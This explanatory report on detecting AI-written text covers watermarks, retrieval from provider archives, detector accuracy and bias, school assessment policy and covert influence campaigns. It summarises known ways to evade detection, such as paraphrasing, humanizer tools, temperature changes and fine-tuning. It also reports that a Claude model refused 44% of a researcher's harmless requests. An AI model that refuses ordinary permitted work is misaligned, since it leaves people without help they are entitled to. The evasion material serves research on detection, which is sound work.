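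In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to add it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for some models, but those who want to avoid detection will leave it off.

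| Provider | Text it marks | Who can check for the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, including educational ones, media and fact-checkers |
| Google | Gemini app and website | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, from autumn 2026; programming interface only if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

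Meta and Microsoft have also promised to mark text by signing the Code, but a given product may not do so yet. It is less clear whether Google marks text that developers obtain through Gemini's API.

In OpenAI's own tests, its detector found the watermark less often in shorter or edited text. With a target false positive rate of 1%, it found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token passages. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊晓丽, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, reports that detection in 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. A student could make that many changes to a 300-word passage in a few minutes, and a paraphrasing program could make them immediately.

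Outsiders can do little to check whether these watermarks work as described. Desyatirikov tried to find out whether Claude's text carries a watermark without having the key. He repeatedly asked Claude to copy out a long number and then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the choice of fruit should shift with the number's last digits. For Claude Fable 5.1, the share of answers naming the fruit it chose most often varied by 57 percentage points between numbers. For two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked, the share varied by 7 and 12 points.

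By November, Anthropic listed those two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked too. Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's, but Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's results, but his planned test was inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more than others. An open-weight model without a watermark also varied by 59 points on a similar test. Even a clear result would only have shown that the model uses a watermark, so a teacher with a single essay would still need the provider's detector.

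Each provider also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise ChatGPT's text. A school that wanted to cover the main chatbots would need access to several detectors, and their false alarms would add up.

Access restrictions may loosen. The blogger Goedecke reads the Code as eventually requiring companies to offer free checks to everyone in the EU. Public access would help teachers, but it would also let a student edit and retest an essay until the watermark disappeared.

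### Searching the provider's stored outputs

A provider can also identify its models' text without a watermark by keeping a copy of everything they write. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider searches the stored copies for a match. An exact search can look for long runs of identical words. A looser search represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, then looks for stored answers whose numbers are similar to those of the submitted text. This can find an essay even after paraphrasing has removed its watermark, because the paraphrase keeps most of the meaning.

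A looser search is more likely to match essays that merely share a subject. Thousands of students may ask for an essay on the causes of the First World War and get much the same points in the same order, and a human writer may make those points too. A larger archive also raises the chance of a false match. If a single comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a search through a billion unrelated answers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

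Retrieval can also wrongly flag students who used a model only for proofreading. When Claude corrects only the grammar of a student's essay, the result carries almost no watermark, because the student chose nearly all the words. But the provider's archive would contain the whole corrected essay, and a search would match it almost perfectly. To clear the student, the provider would have to check that the essay was already in the prompt.

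Provider records reduce users' privacy partly because the provider has to keep conversations, or detailed traces of them, for as long as somebody might want to check a text. Users who delete their chats would expect the copies to disappear too. Storing only hashes of short phrases would reveal less, but the provider could no longer match paraphrases.

Deciding who may ask is also hard. A university could submit an essay, but an employer could submit an anonymous complaint, and a government could submit a dissident's leaflet. Even a "yes" would tell them that the author had used that chatbot, and a provider that kept account details with the text could then come under pressure to name the author. The watermark detectors avoid most of this risk. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark and doesn't reveal users or prompts, and Anthropic says its watermark contains no information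 about the user.

Providers already do something similar in their own investigations. Anthropic, for example, matched Claude's output to Russian state media. But it started with suspicious accounts and searched online for the text they had generated, which is much narrower than letting outsiders search every user's conversations.

### Why the evidence disappears with self-hosting

A provider has no record of what a self-hosted model writes, so there is nothing to search. The usual watermarks fail as well, because software separate from the model adds them. Google describes the open-source SynthID Text as a logits processor, which is software that adjusts the model's scores before it picks a token. Someone who runs the model can leave that software out.

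Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark into the weights. Bakshi and colleagues change the model's last layer, a matrix *U* that turns the internal state *h* into a score for every token. They publish *U* + Δ*W* instead of *U*, so the scores become *Uh* + Δ*Wh*. The added term works like a green list. They train it to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings, so the watermark is more likely to survive paraphrasing.

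The developer keeps the original matrix private and uses both versions to test a text:

LLR = (1/*T*) × Σ log(*p*(marked) / *p*(original))

Here *p*(marked) and *p*(original) are the probabilities that the two versions give to each of the text's *T* tokens. A high average means the text fits the marked version better. The method caught at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Unlike a count of green tokens, this score has no fixed expected value for unmarked text, so the developer has to calibrate it on examples.

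The method doesn't work for models whose original weights are already public, because anyone can download the unmarked version. These include the Llama 3 models that CopyCop very likely used. An operator who wants to avoid the watermark in a future model could also keep using an older one and accept somewhat lower quality.

Watermarks in a model's weights also have to survive changes to the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested existing methods against merging, compression and further training, and found that none was durable. People make the same changes to run a model on a laptop or to uncensor it, so an operator could weaken a watermark without knowing it was there.

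Newer watermarks survive changes to a model's weights better than earlier ones. *MarkTune* (2025) trains the model to produce a stronger watermark while keeping its writing close to a high-quality reference, and reports that the watermark is very robust to such changes. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its watermark was still detectable in 70% of texts after 300 steps of further training and in 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for earlier methods.

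Those figures are for a 5% false positive rate, which is far too high for finding rare posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from the retrained model, the detector would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 495. Fine-tuning also costs little, so an operator who wanted to remove a watermark could train for longer.

### How much use the watermarks cover

Watermarks could cover much of students' chatbot use, because nearly all the use recorded in surveys involves hosted chatbots and essays are long enough for a strong statistical test. They now cover much less in many countries. OpenAI doesn't watermark ChatGPT's text by default in the United States or Britain, and although Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere, few American teenagers use Claude. OpenAI could provide most of the missing coverage by extending its textGrain watermark to the rest of the world, but students could still paraphrase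 the marked text.

Even if every company watermarked everything its models wrote, watermarks would cover only some of the text in covert campaigns. They could help with operations like LKM's fake news sites, because full-length articles give a detector enough text and fact-checkers can apply to use Anthropic's detector. They would not affect a network like CopyCop. An operator could also write with a hosted model and rephrase the result with a small local one. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* similarly concludes that watermarks will mainly help manage text from popular models and will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

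Strict marking could sharpen this division by giving careful users another reason to run their own models. People reacted strongly to Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, but their reaction doesn't show a shift to self-hosting. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users who cancelled their Claude subscriptions, but those users may have moved to another hosted chatbot. A program that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, but people who want such a program presumably mean to keep using the marked model. The 30% of ChatGPT users who said they would use it less were only predicting their own behaviour, and they weren't necessarily planning to run a model at home.

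Most students could avoid a watermark more easily by using a paraphrasing program or a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text than by switching to an open-weight model. Misinformation operators who already worry about a provider's records have more reason to switch, but their choices are also the hardest to observe.

Researchers could use OpenAI's regional rollout to test for a shift to open-weight models by comparing downloads of those models in the EU and elsewhere, before and after ChatGPT's text in the EU began to carry the watermark. A rise in worldwide downloads would be much weaker evidence, because the supply of uncensored models was already growing quickly before Anthropic or OpenAI marked any text.

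## Checking a student's work

Outside the EU, most text from ChatGPT carries no watermark, so a school checking an essay usually has to rely on a detector that analyzes the writing itself. Coursework suits such detectors in some ways, because essays usually provide hundreds of words or more to analyze and a few hosted chatbots account for most of the recorded use. But a flag can get a student punished, so the false positive rate has to be very low. Many students also mix their own writing with a model's, often within the rules, so a verdict of "human" or "machine" doesn't show whether a student broke them.

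### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90% of AI text. It correctly flags 90 essays. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human essays, 9 students face a false accusation, and about 9% of all flags are wrong. If it wrongly flags 5%, 45 students face a false accusation, and a third of all flags are wrong.

Each student's risk also adds up over a degree. If every human essay had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who wrote 20 essays would have an 18% chance of getting at least one. The errors probably cluster, because a student whose style sets off a detector once is likely to set it off again. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some would get several, and a teacher could mistake the repetition for proof of cheating.

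Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the university had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and estimated that almost 1,500 of the flags were false. That estimate assumes a 1% false positive rate and is not a count of actual mistakes. The university's hearing records are more direct evidence of a problem, since a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

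### How accurate the leading detectors are

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated a counterpart to every passage. Three commercial detectors and an open-source RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output then scored all the texts.

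The table shows the range of error rates across genres and generators. The short texts are the two kinds of review, which averaged about 80 and 130 words. The others averaged between 200 and 1,000 words. For the last column, Jabarian and Imas ran the AI texts of all lengths through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged (longer / short) | AI texts missed (longer / short) | AI texts missed after rewriting |
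|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.1% / 0.5–0.8% | 0–1% / 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality | 0–0.3% / 1.7–2.2% | 0–2% / 0–4% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–1% / 1.0–2.4% | 0–5% / 1–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 53–78% / 31–52% | 1–29% / 17–51% | 15–95% |

These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose each genre's threshold using the same passages on which they measured errors. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI text. Originality missed 3% to 37%, depending on the generator. Passages under 50 words, about the length of a short exam answer, were harder to classify, and Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews of that length.

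Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors under the caps on false positives that they propose. A cap of 0.5% allows about ten false flags in their 1,992 human passages. Under that cap, Pangram missed less than 0.5% of each generator's text, Originality missed 1% to 23%, and GPTZero missed all of it. GPTZero gave some human passages such high scores that its false positive rate could not fall below 0.7% unless it flagged nothing. Under a 1% cap, it missed no more than 3%, so a small change in policy can decide whether a detector is usable. For education, Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap, partly because it makes a flag less likely when a student has only used a tool such as Grammarly.

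The corpus contains no student essays, so it can't show how often these detectors would wrongly flag students' own work. Jabarian and Imas also tested the commercial detectors only on text from closed models, using four generators in the main study and adding GPT-3.5 in an appendix. Their results are therefore much more relevant to a school whose students use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini than to one where many use open-weight models such as DeepSeek or Qwen.

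*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Among people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. These rates are per applicant, so they already include the extra risk from submitting several essays. They count only clear verdicts of "AI". Both detectors made many more mistakes when verdicts of "mixed" were also counted, so a school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating risks many more false accusations.

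The study could not measure how much AI text the detectors missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. Epoch AI, a research group, measured this in June 2026 using text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model got only a short prompt, the same three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of its text. When it also got five passages by a particular author and instructions to imitate them, they missed 10% to 18% of its text, and about a quarter of the scientific writing. A student could do the same with five of their own old essays. However, the test used well-known writers, and a typical student's style may be easier or harder for a model to copy.

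### Essays that are partly the student's own

In *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested detectors on every level of their scale from unaided to fully generated essays. They started with 916 student essays, most of them around 300 words long, and had GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B produce the assisted and generated versions. The table gives AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the first two rows, a student essay improved by a model counts as human, and the figure is the chance that the detector scores it lower than an essay generated from the task alone. The other rows compare AI text with unaided student essays.

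| What the model did | Fast-DetectGPT | DetectGPT | Ghostbuster | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrected the student's grammar | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Rewrote the student's essay | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Wrote from a summary | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Wrote from a summary and the task | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Wrote from the task alone | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
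| Rewrote another model's essay | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased a generated essay to hide it | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

All four detectors separated unaided essays from generated ones well, but did worse at separating two essays that a model had edited or written. RoBERTa gave a student's grammar-corrected essay a higher score than a fully generated one 27% of the time. Gehring and Paaßen had trained it only on unaided and fully generated essays, and they recommend training on essays with every level of model involvement.

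How well a detector works depends on the school's policy. RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.94 if the policy allowed only unaided essays, 0.71 if it also allowed a model to rewrite a student's draft, and 0.59 if it also allowed a model to write the essay from a summary and the task. Under the same three policies, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.72. A strict ban is the easiest policy to enforce with a detector, but many teachers don't want one, and Palmer (2026) reports in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* that academics have reached no consensus on where acceptable help ends.

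Whether the generator was open or closed made little difference to detection. Every detector recognised Llama's essays at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.95 on Llama's essays and 0.93 on GPT's, but only 0.90 on the two together, so covering a wider range of models reduced its score more than covering an open-weight model did.

Commercial detectors also flag assisted writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash improve 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Karr and colleagues describe this as a risk to honest students, which is only partly fair, because their prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human. That goes well beyond fixing grammar,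 and some universities would forbid it. The flags were correct in that a model had changed the wording, but they could not show whose ideas the abstracts contained, which is often what academic rules are about.

### Bias against non-native writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair comes from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers, written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and one flagged nearly 98%, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

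The explanation was that detectors of the time treated predictable text as machine-written, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose common words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, describes a test of this. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified theirs. A non-native student could therefore have lowered the risk of an accusation by using AI to enrich an essay's vocabulary.

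Later studies have had more varied results. Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which is shorter than most essays, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The mechanism may not apply in every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers.

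*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) shows how much false-positive rates depend on the detector. The study tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% and an old RoBERTa detector flagged 93%. Editing by native speakers raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32% but lowered the rate of MAGE, a trained detector, from 17% to 8%. These rates show that some detectors are unusable on such writing, but they don't show bias, because the study has no comparison group of native writers.

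The strongest evidence against a continuing gap is the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, who found no higher false positive rate with GPTZero and Pangram for international applicants, or for those who had taken TOEFL or IELTS. This is reassuring, but applicants to a competitive American programme probably write better English than many first-year students. A school with many non-native students should test its own detector on their writing before relying on it.

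A detector with equal false positive rates across groups could still lead to unequal rates of accusation. Isley and colleagues estimate that 69% of international applicants in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay, compared with 39% of domestic ones. Students who write in a second language have more reason to ask a model to polish their prose, and the detectors in Karr and colleagues' test often flagged polished prose.

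### Rewriting tools and what runs them

Students who want to hide their AI use can paste an essay into a rewriting tool, sometimes sold as a "humanizer". The evidence on how well these tools work is contradictory. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero missed much of the AI text rewritten with StealthGPT, but Pangram missed hardly any. When Karr and colleagues rewrote AI-written abstracts with Undetectable AI, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. The tests used different rewriting tools, versions of Pangram and kinds of text, so a school can't assume that a detector that catches text rewritten with one tool will catch text rewritten with another.

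Rewriting can also introduce errors, and Karr and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning. In an example from Jabarian and Imas, StealthGPT reworded a story about a failed vote in the North Dakota Senate and blamed the outcome on "a recent court loss" that had not happened. A marker who knows the subject could notice such a mistake without a detector.

Some rewriting models are open-weight, such as DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser that Gehring and Paaßen used for the hardest level of their scale. It lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93, but Fast-DetectGPT detected the paraphrased essays even more easily than the originals. It is unclear which models the commercial tools run on, and Karr and colleagues could not establish how Undetectable AI works. A small company has good reasons to fine-tune an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, since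 this is cheap and no other provider can refuse its requests, but these incentives alone don't show that the companies do so.

If some companies do this, the final wording of some essays that began in ChatGPT comes from a privately altered open-weight model. The school, like investigators of CopyCop, couldn't download the exact model behind a text. But anyone can subscribe to a rewriting tool, so a detector's developers can collect thousands of examples and train on them, whereas an influence operation doesn't sell samples of its output. Pangram's own figures suggest this works. The forum post *one pager brief on pangram labs* quotes detection rates on rewritten text of 73% for the company's basic model and 94% for one designed to handle such tools.

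Students can try to evade a detector without a separate tool by asking a chatbot to write less like a chatbot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested this with o1-pro, a closed OpenAI model. GPTZero detected 47% of the resulting articles, down from 77% with an ordinary prompt, while Pangram still detected at least 90%.

### Experienced human readers

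Russell and colleagues mainly studied how well people detect AI text. They paid readers to judge 300 articles, half of them human-written, and to explain each decision. Four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet were confident in their answers.

Five people who often used chatbots for writing did far better. Their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles, and it caught every article written by o1-pro to sound human. They noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure, and vague, optimistic endings. Pangram was the only automatic detector that came close.

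A school would find this near-perfect result hard to reproduce. It came from five votes per article, which would cost a school at least $10 an essay at the rate the study paid. Individual readers varied a great deal. One caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of those written to sound human, and another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch of 60. The human articles also came from professional publications, and students write differently. The majority vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but the true false positive rate could still be about 2%.

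The five admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues did less well, with an AUROC of 0.70 measured against GPTZero's labels. Each judged up to 100 essays, and one rated nearly every essay as probably human. A teacher's suspicion is therefore a weak reason for an accusation unless that teacher has a good record on texts of known origin.

### A design for coursework

**Detectors should be trained on current hosted models and updated often.** In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors only on each company's earlier versions and set them to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 of the 20 later versions, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of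 those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

The two failures came with the largest changes in vocabulary. Open weights don't explain them, since GPT-5 is closed and the detectors still worked on every new version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Developers could therefore compare a new model's word frequencies with those of older models, and retrain their detectors at once if the frequencies differ a lot. Schools also need to ask vendors which models they have tested their detectors on. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts in this study but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

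**Set the false positive rate on real student writing.** A school can use essays from before November 2022, sorted by length, subject and the writers' first language. It needs a lot of them. If a detector flags none of *n* human essays, the highest plausible false positive rate, with 95% confidence, is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*

To show that a detector's false-flag rate is below 0.5%, a school needs about 600 essays without a single false flag, and it needs that many for each group it wants to check separately. Students may object to this use of their work. *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism* (Reilly, 2026) describes complaints from universities and student groups about a plan to train AI models on submitted essays. Testing a detector on old essays is a more limited use, but a school should still ask permission or remove names.

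The school also has to prepare new essays the same way as the test essays. Isley and colleagues removed headers and essay questions before running GPTZero, and this changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. A teacher who uploads a file with the assignment sheet still in it could cause a false flag.

**A detector should score parts of a text as well as the whole.** A student who wrote four pages and pasted in a fifth should not get the same result as one who pasted all five. But scores are less reliable for shorter passages. According to Pudasaini and Lillis, Turnitin reports a false positive rate below 1% for documents and below 4% for sentences. At 4%, an honest essay of 50 sentences would contain two false flags on average. Scoring paragraphs or pages is safer. Even that won't separate the student's text from the model's when the student has edited the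 model's sentences one by one, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research in which detectors did poorly on such text.

**Other evidence can supplement the score.** Drafts and edit history can show whether an essay was written over several days or pasted in all at once, and a short conversation can show whether the student understands it. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a university teacher's account, describes a course that combined these methods. In spring 2026 the teacher told students that Pangram would check their reading responses, required links to version histories and gave zeros for AI-written work. The share of flagged responses fell to 6%, from 42% the term before. The teacher changed several things at once in a single course, so it is hard to tell which mattered, and some students may have learned to avoid being flagged without giving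 up AI.

Edit history can mislead too. A student can retype an AI essay, and an honest student may write offline and paste in the result. Answers to oral questions are harder to fake, but a nervous student may answer badly about an essay they wrote themselves.

### Whether a score should count towards a penalty

Many critics think schools should not use detector scores in misconduct cases at all. Goldbach (2026), a founder who used to build plagiarism software, points out in the opinion article *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a plagiarism checker produces the copied source, which anyone can compare with the essay, while a detector produces a number that an accused student has no way to rebut. Gehring and Paaßen likewise conclude that the detectors they tested are unsuitable for schools. Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities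 shun AI detectors*, reports that some American universities have already turned away from the software, and Token Runner lists Yale and Vanderbilt among those that have disabled Turnitin's AI detector.

Critics are right to object to penalties based on a detector score alone. In the example with 1,000 essays and a 1% false positive rate, the odds that a flagged student used AI are 90 to 9, or 10 to 1. If the school punished everyone it flagged, 1 in 11 of those students would be innocent. Other evidence can change these odds substantially. Suppose students who used AI are five times as likely as honest students to be unable to explain their essays. The odds for a flagged student who can't explain the essay are then 50 to 1. Suppose instead that the edit history shows many hours of gradual drafting, and that such a history is ten times as common among honest students. The odds then fall to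 1 to 1, and a fair panel would not punish the student. These ratios are invented, and they can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A second detector's score can't be used this way, because both detectors may respond to the same features of a student's style.

A school can also use a detector's score to choose which students to talk to, without treating the score as proof of guilt. If each conversation takes 15 minutes, talking to the 99 flagged students takes about 25 hours, while talking to all 1,000 takes 250. The school could also invite some unflagged students at random, so that an invitation is not an accusation. Talking to them would give the school some idea of how many AI-written essays the detector misses. A school without a detector would still have to deal with suspicions from teachers, many of whom judge AI text less accurately than the best software.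 But a course that can't spare the time for drafts or conversations has no fair way to act on a flag, and would do better to move more of its assessment into a supervised room.

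## Finding a covert campaign

An investigator looking for a covert campaign usually has less information than a teacher checking an essay. The texts are short posts or rewritten news articles, nobody outside the operation knows which model wrote them, and the operators may have altered the model. LKM's fake news sites published in about 20 languages, so a detector that works only in English would miss much of a campaign like that. Campaign posts are also rare among everything people publish on a platform, so at a false positive rate that suits a school, false alarms would far outnumber them. The investigator's main advantage is that operators have to publish many texts from the same accounts or sites to have any effect, and the investigator can judge those texts together.

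### Single posts

In 2024, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues tested detectors on single posts. They assumed an attacker who runs a model of 1 to 10 billion parameters on private hardware and can change its settings and prompts, but doesn't retrain it to avoid detection. They had six open-weight models continue CNN articles from their first ten words, then cut the results to 500 characters. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human CNN excerpts. A platform could set thresholds the same way, because this step needs only human text, not confirmed examples from the attacker.

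The table shows the share of posts by Zephyr that each detector caught. Zephyr was the hardest of the six generators to detect. Electra is a text-analysis model similar to RoBERTa. The researchers trained one version on text from Mistral and another on text from three models.

| Detector | Default settings | Higher temperature | Repetition penalty | Paraphrased | BBC articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
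| Fast-DetectGPT | 86% | 54% | 24% | 45% | 5% |
| GPTZero | 88% | 54% | 89% | 90% | 10% |
| Electra, one model | 93% | 77% | 59% | 71% | 32% |
| Electra, three models | 95% | 88% | 85% | 94% | 40% |

Raising a model's temperature takes seconds, and that alone reduced the share of posts that Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero caught to about half. Electra trained on text from three models coped well with every change to the machine text, and it would have ranked first in a benchmark that tested only new generators and evasion tricks. But it failed on new human text, wrongly flagging 40% of 10,000 BBC excerpts, although the researchers thought these differed from the CNN excerpts mainly in using British English.

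The GPTZero version in the test dates from April 2024, so these rates don't describe the current product. Later work suggests that attackers have become harder to detect. Dawkins and colleagues considered attackers who retrain the model, which the earlier test had assumed they don't do. They fine-tuned GPT and Llama models on up to 2,000 tweets, then had them write about 11 contested topics such as abortion and the war in Ukraine. On an even mix of human and machine tweets, GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time when the machine tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o, but only 49.4% of the time after fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing.

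A RoBERTa detector trained on tweets from the exact model did better, but its accuracy still fell from 99.9% to 71.6% on the closed model. On the fine-tuned Llama models, it was at least 80% accurate. Investigators wouldn't normally have tweets from the exact model, and detectors trained on the ordinary versions of these models were right only 50% to 56% of the time on the fine-tuned versions. In a study with 250 participants, people correctly classified only 54% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from fine-tuned GPT-4o.

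### From posts to accounts

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1,000 come from a campaign and people wrote the rest themselves. A detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag 800 campaign posts and 49,950 human ones. Only 1.6% of the flagged posts would come from the campaign, so a moderator would have to read about 63 of them to find one.

Now suppose that every account wrote 20 of these posts. There are 50 campaign accounts and 49,950 human ones, and the platform flags an account only if the detector flagged at least 12 of its 20 posts. If each post has the same independent chance *p* of a flag, the chance that an account reaches 12 is

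Pr(12 or more) = Σ C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 12 to 20

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts out of 20. With *p* = 0.8, the result is 99%. With *p* = 0.05, it is about one in 50 billion. The platform would therefore find 49 or 50 of the campaign accounts and almost certainly no human ones, using the same detector that was nearly useless on single posts.

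Even a much weaker signal can identify campaign accounts when combined across many posts. If the detector flagged only 15% of campaign posts and 5% of human ones, a platform with 200 posts per account could require 25 flagged posts before it flagged the account. This would catch about 86% of campaign accounts and wrongly flag fewer than one in 30,000 human ones. But if private fine-tuning made the campaign's posts indistinguishable from human posts, the detector would flag both at 5%, and no number of posts would help.

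Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested account scoring on real bots. They first built training data by having two open-weight models imitate 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Each model received a description of the user, and in half the cases some of the user's earlier conversations, then wrote its own reply to a message the user had answered. Detectors trained on these pairs of real and generated replies reached an AUROC of up to 0.97 on new messages of the same kind.

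The real bots came from the Twitter botnet that Yang and Menczer had found through leaked refusals. On single messages from these bots, the best detector's AUROC was only 0.72. When the researchers averaged the scores of each account's messages, the best AUROC rose to 0.989, and 20 messages per account were enough for about 0.97. Averaging also helped detectors that had never seen the new training data. Binoculars rose from 0.55 to 0.69, and a detector trained on other social-media text from 0.62 to 0.86.

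These bots were unusually easy to detect because they date from 2023 and had already revealed that they were bots. The training data also came from models instructed to imitate someone, not from models fine-tuned on that person's writing. The best detector's AUROC on single messages was above 0.9 in 16 languages but only about 0.73 in Chinese. If the account scores had a false positive rate of even 1%, the platform in the example would flag about 500 human accounts, ten for every campaign account.

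### When errors follow the writer

The calculation for 20 posts assumes that false flags on the same person's posts are independent. This is unlikely, because people have steady habits of vocabulary and sentence structure. Suppose the average false positive rate is still 5%, but 2% of people write in a style that sets off the detector 70% of the time, while everyone else gets a false flag on about 3.7% of posts. The 12-hit rule would then flag about 890 human accounts along with the 50 from the campaign. Requiring 16 hits would still flag about 240 people and would miss more than a third of the campaign accounts. Collecting more posts would make matters worse, because these people's style would keep setting off the detector.

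Detectors' errors can cluster on the same texts. In the 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers, all seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, as Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?* The average false positive rate was 61.3%, so if the errors had been independent, all seven detectors would have wrongly flagged at most about three of the same essays. *Style as a Confound* found that editing a manuscript changed detectors' scores even though the author and content stayed the same, and that heavier editing went with larger changes.

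Neither result directly measures how often one person gets repeated false flags. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* doesn't either, because it used only one post per author. It ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and the detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. A platform can measure repeated false flags by scoring whole accounts from before ChatGPT and counting how many reach the threshold. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such accounts with none reaching the threshold. Even at that rate, five innocent accounts could be flagged in the example.

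Adding a second detector may help if it makes different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and a version of Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. There were 5,278 pages that both detectors flagged, compared with 5,422 expected if their false positives were independent. This result differed sharply from that of the seven detectors of 2023, so a platform should test a particular pair on old human text before assuming how their errors overlap. On AI-involved text, the two detectors' results were correlated, so the second caught fewer of the first's misses than it would have if the results were independent.

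### What CopyCop's articles gave away

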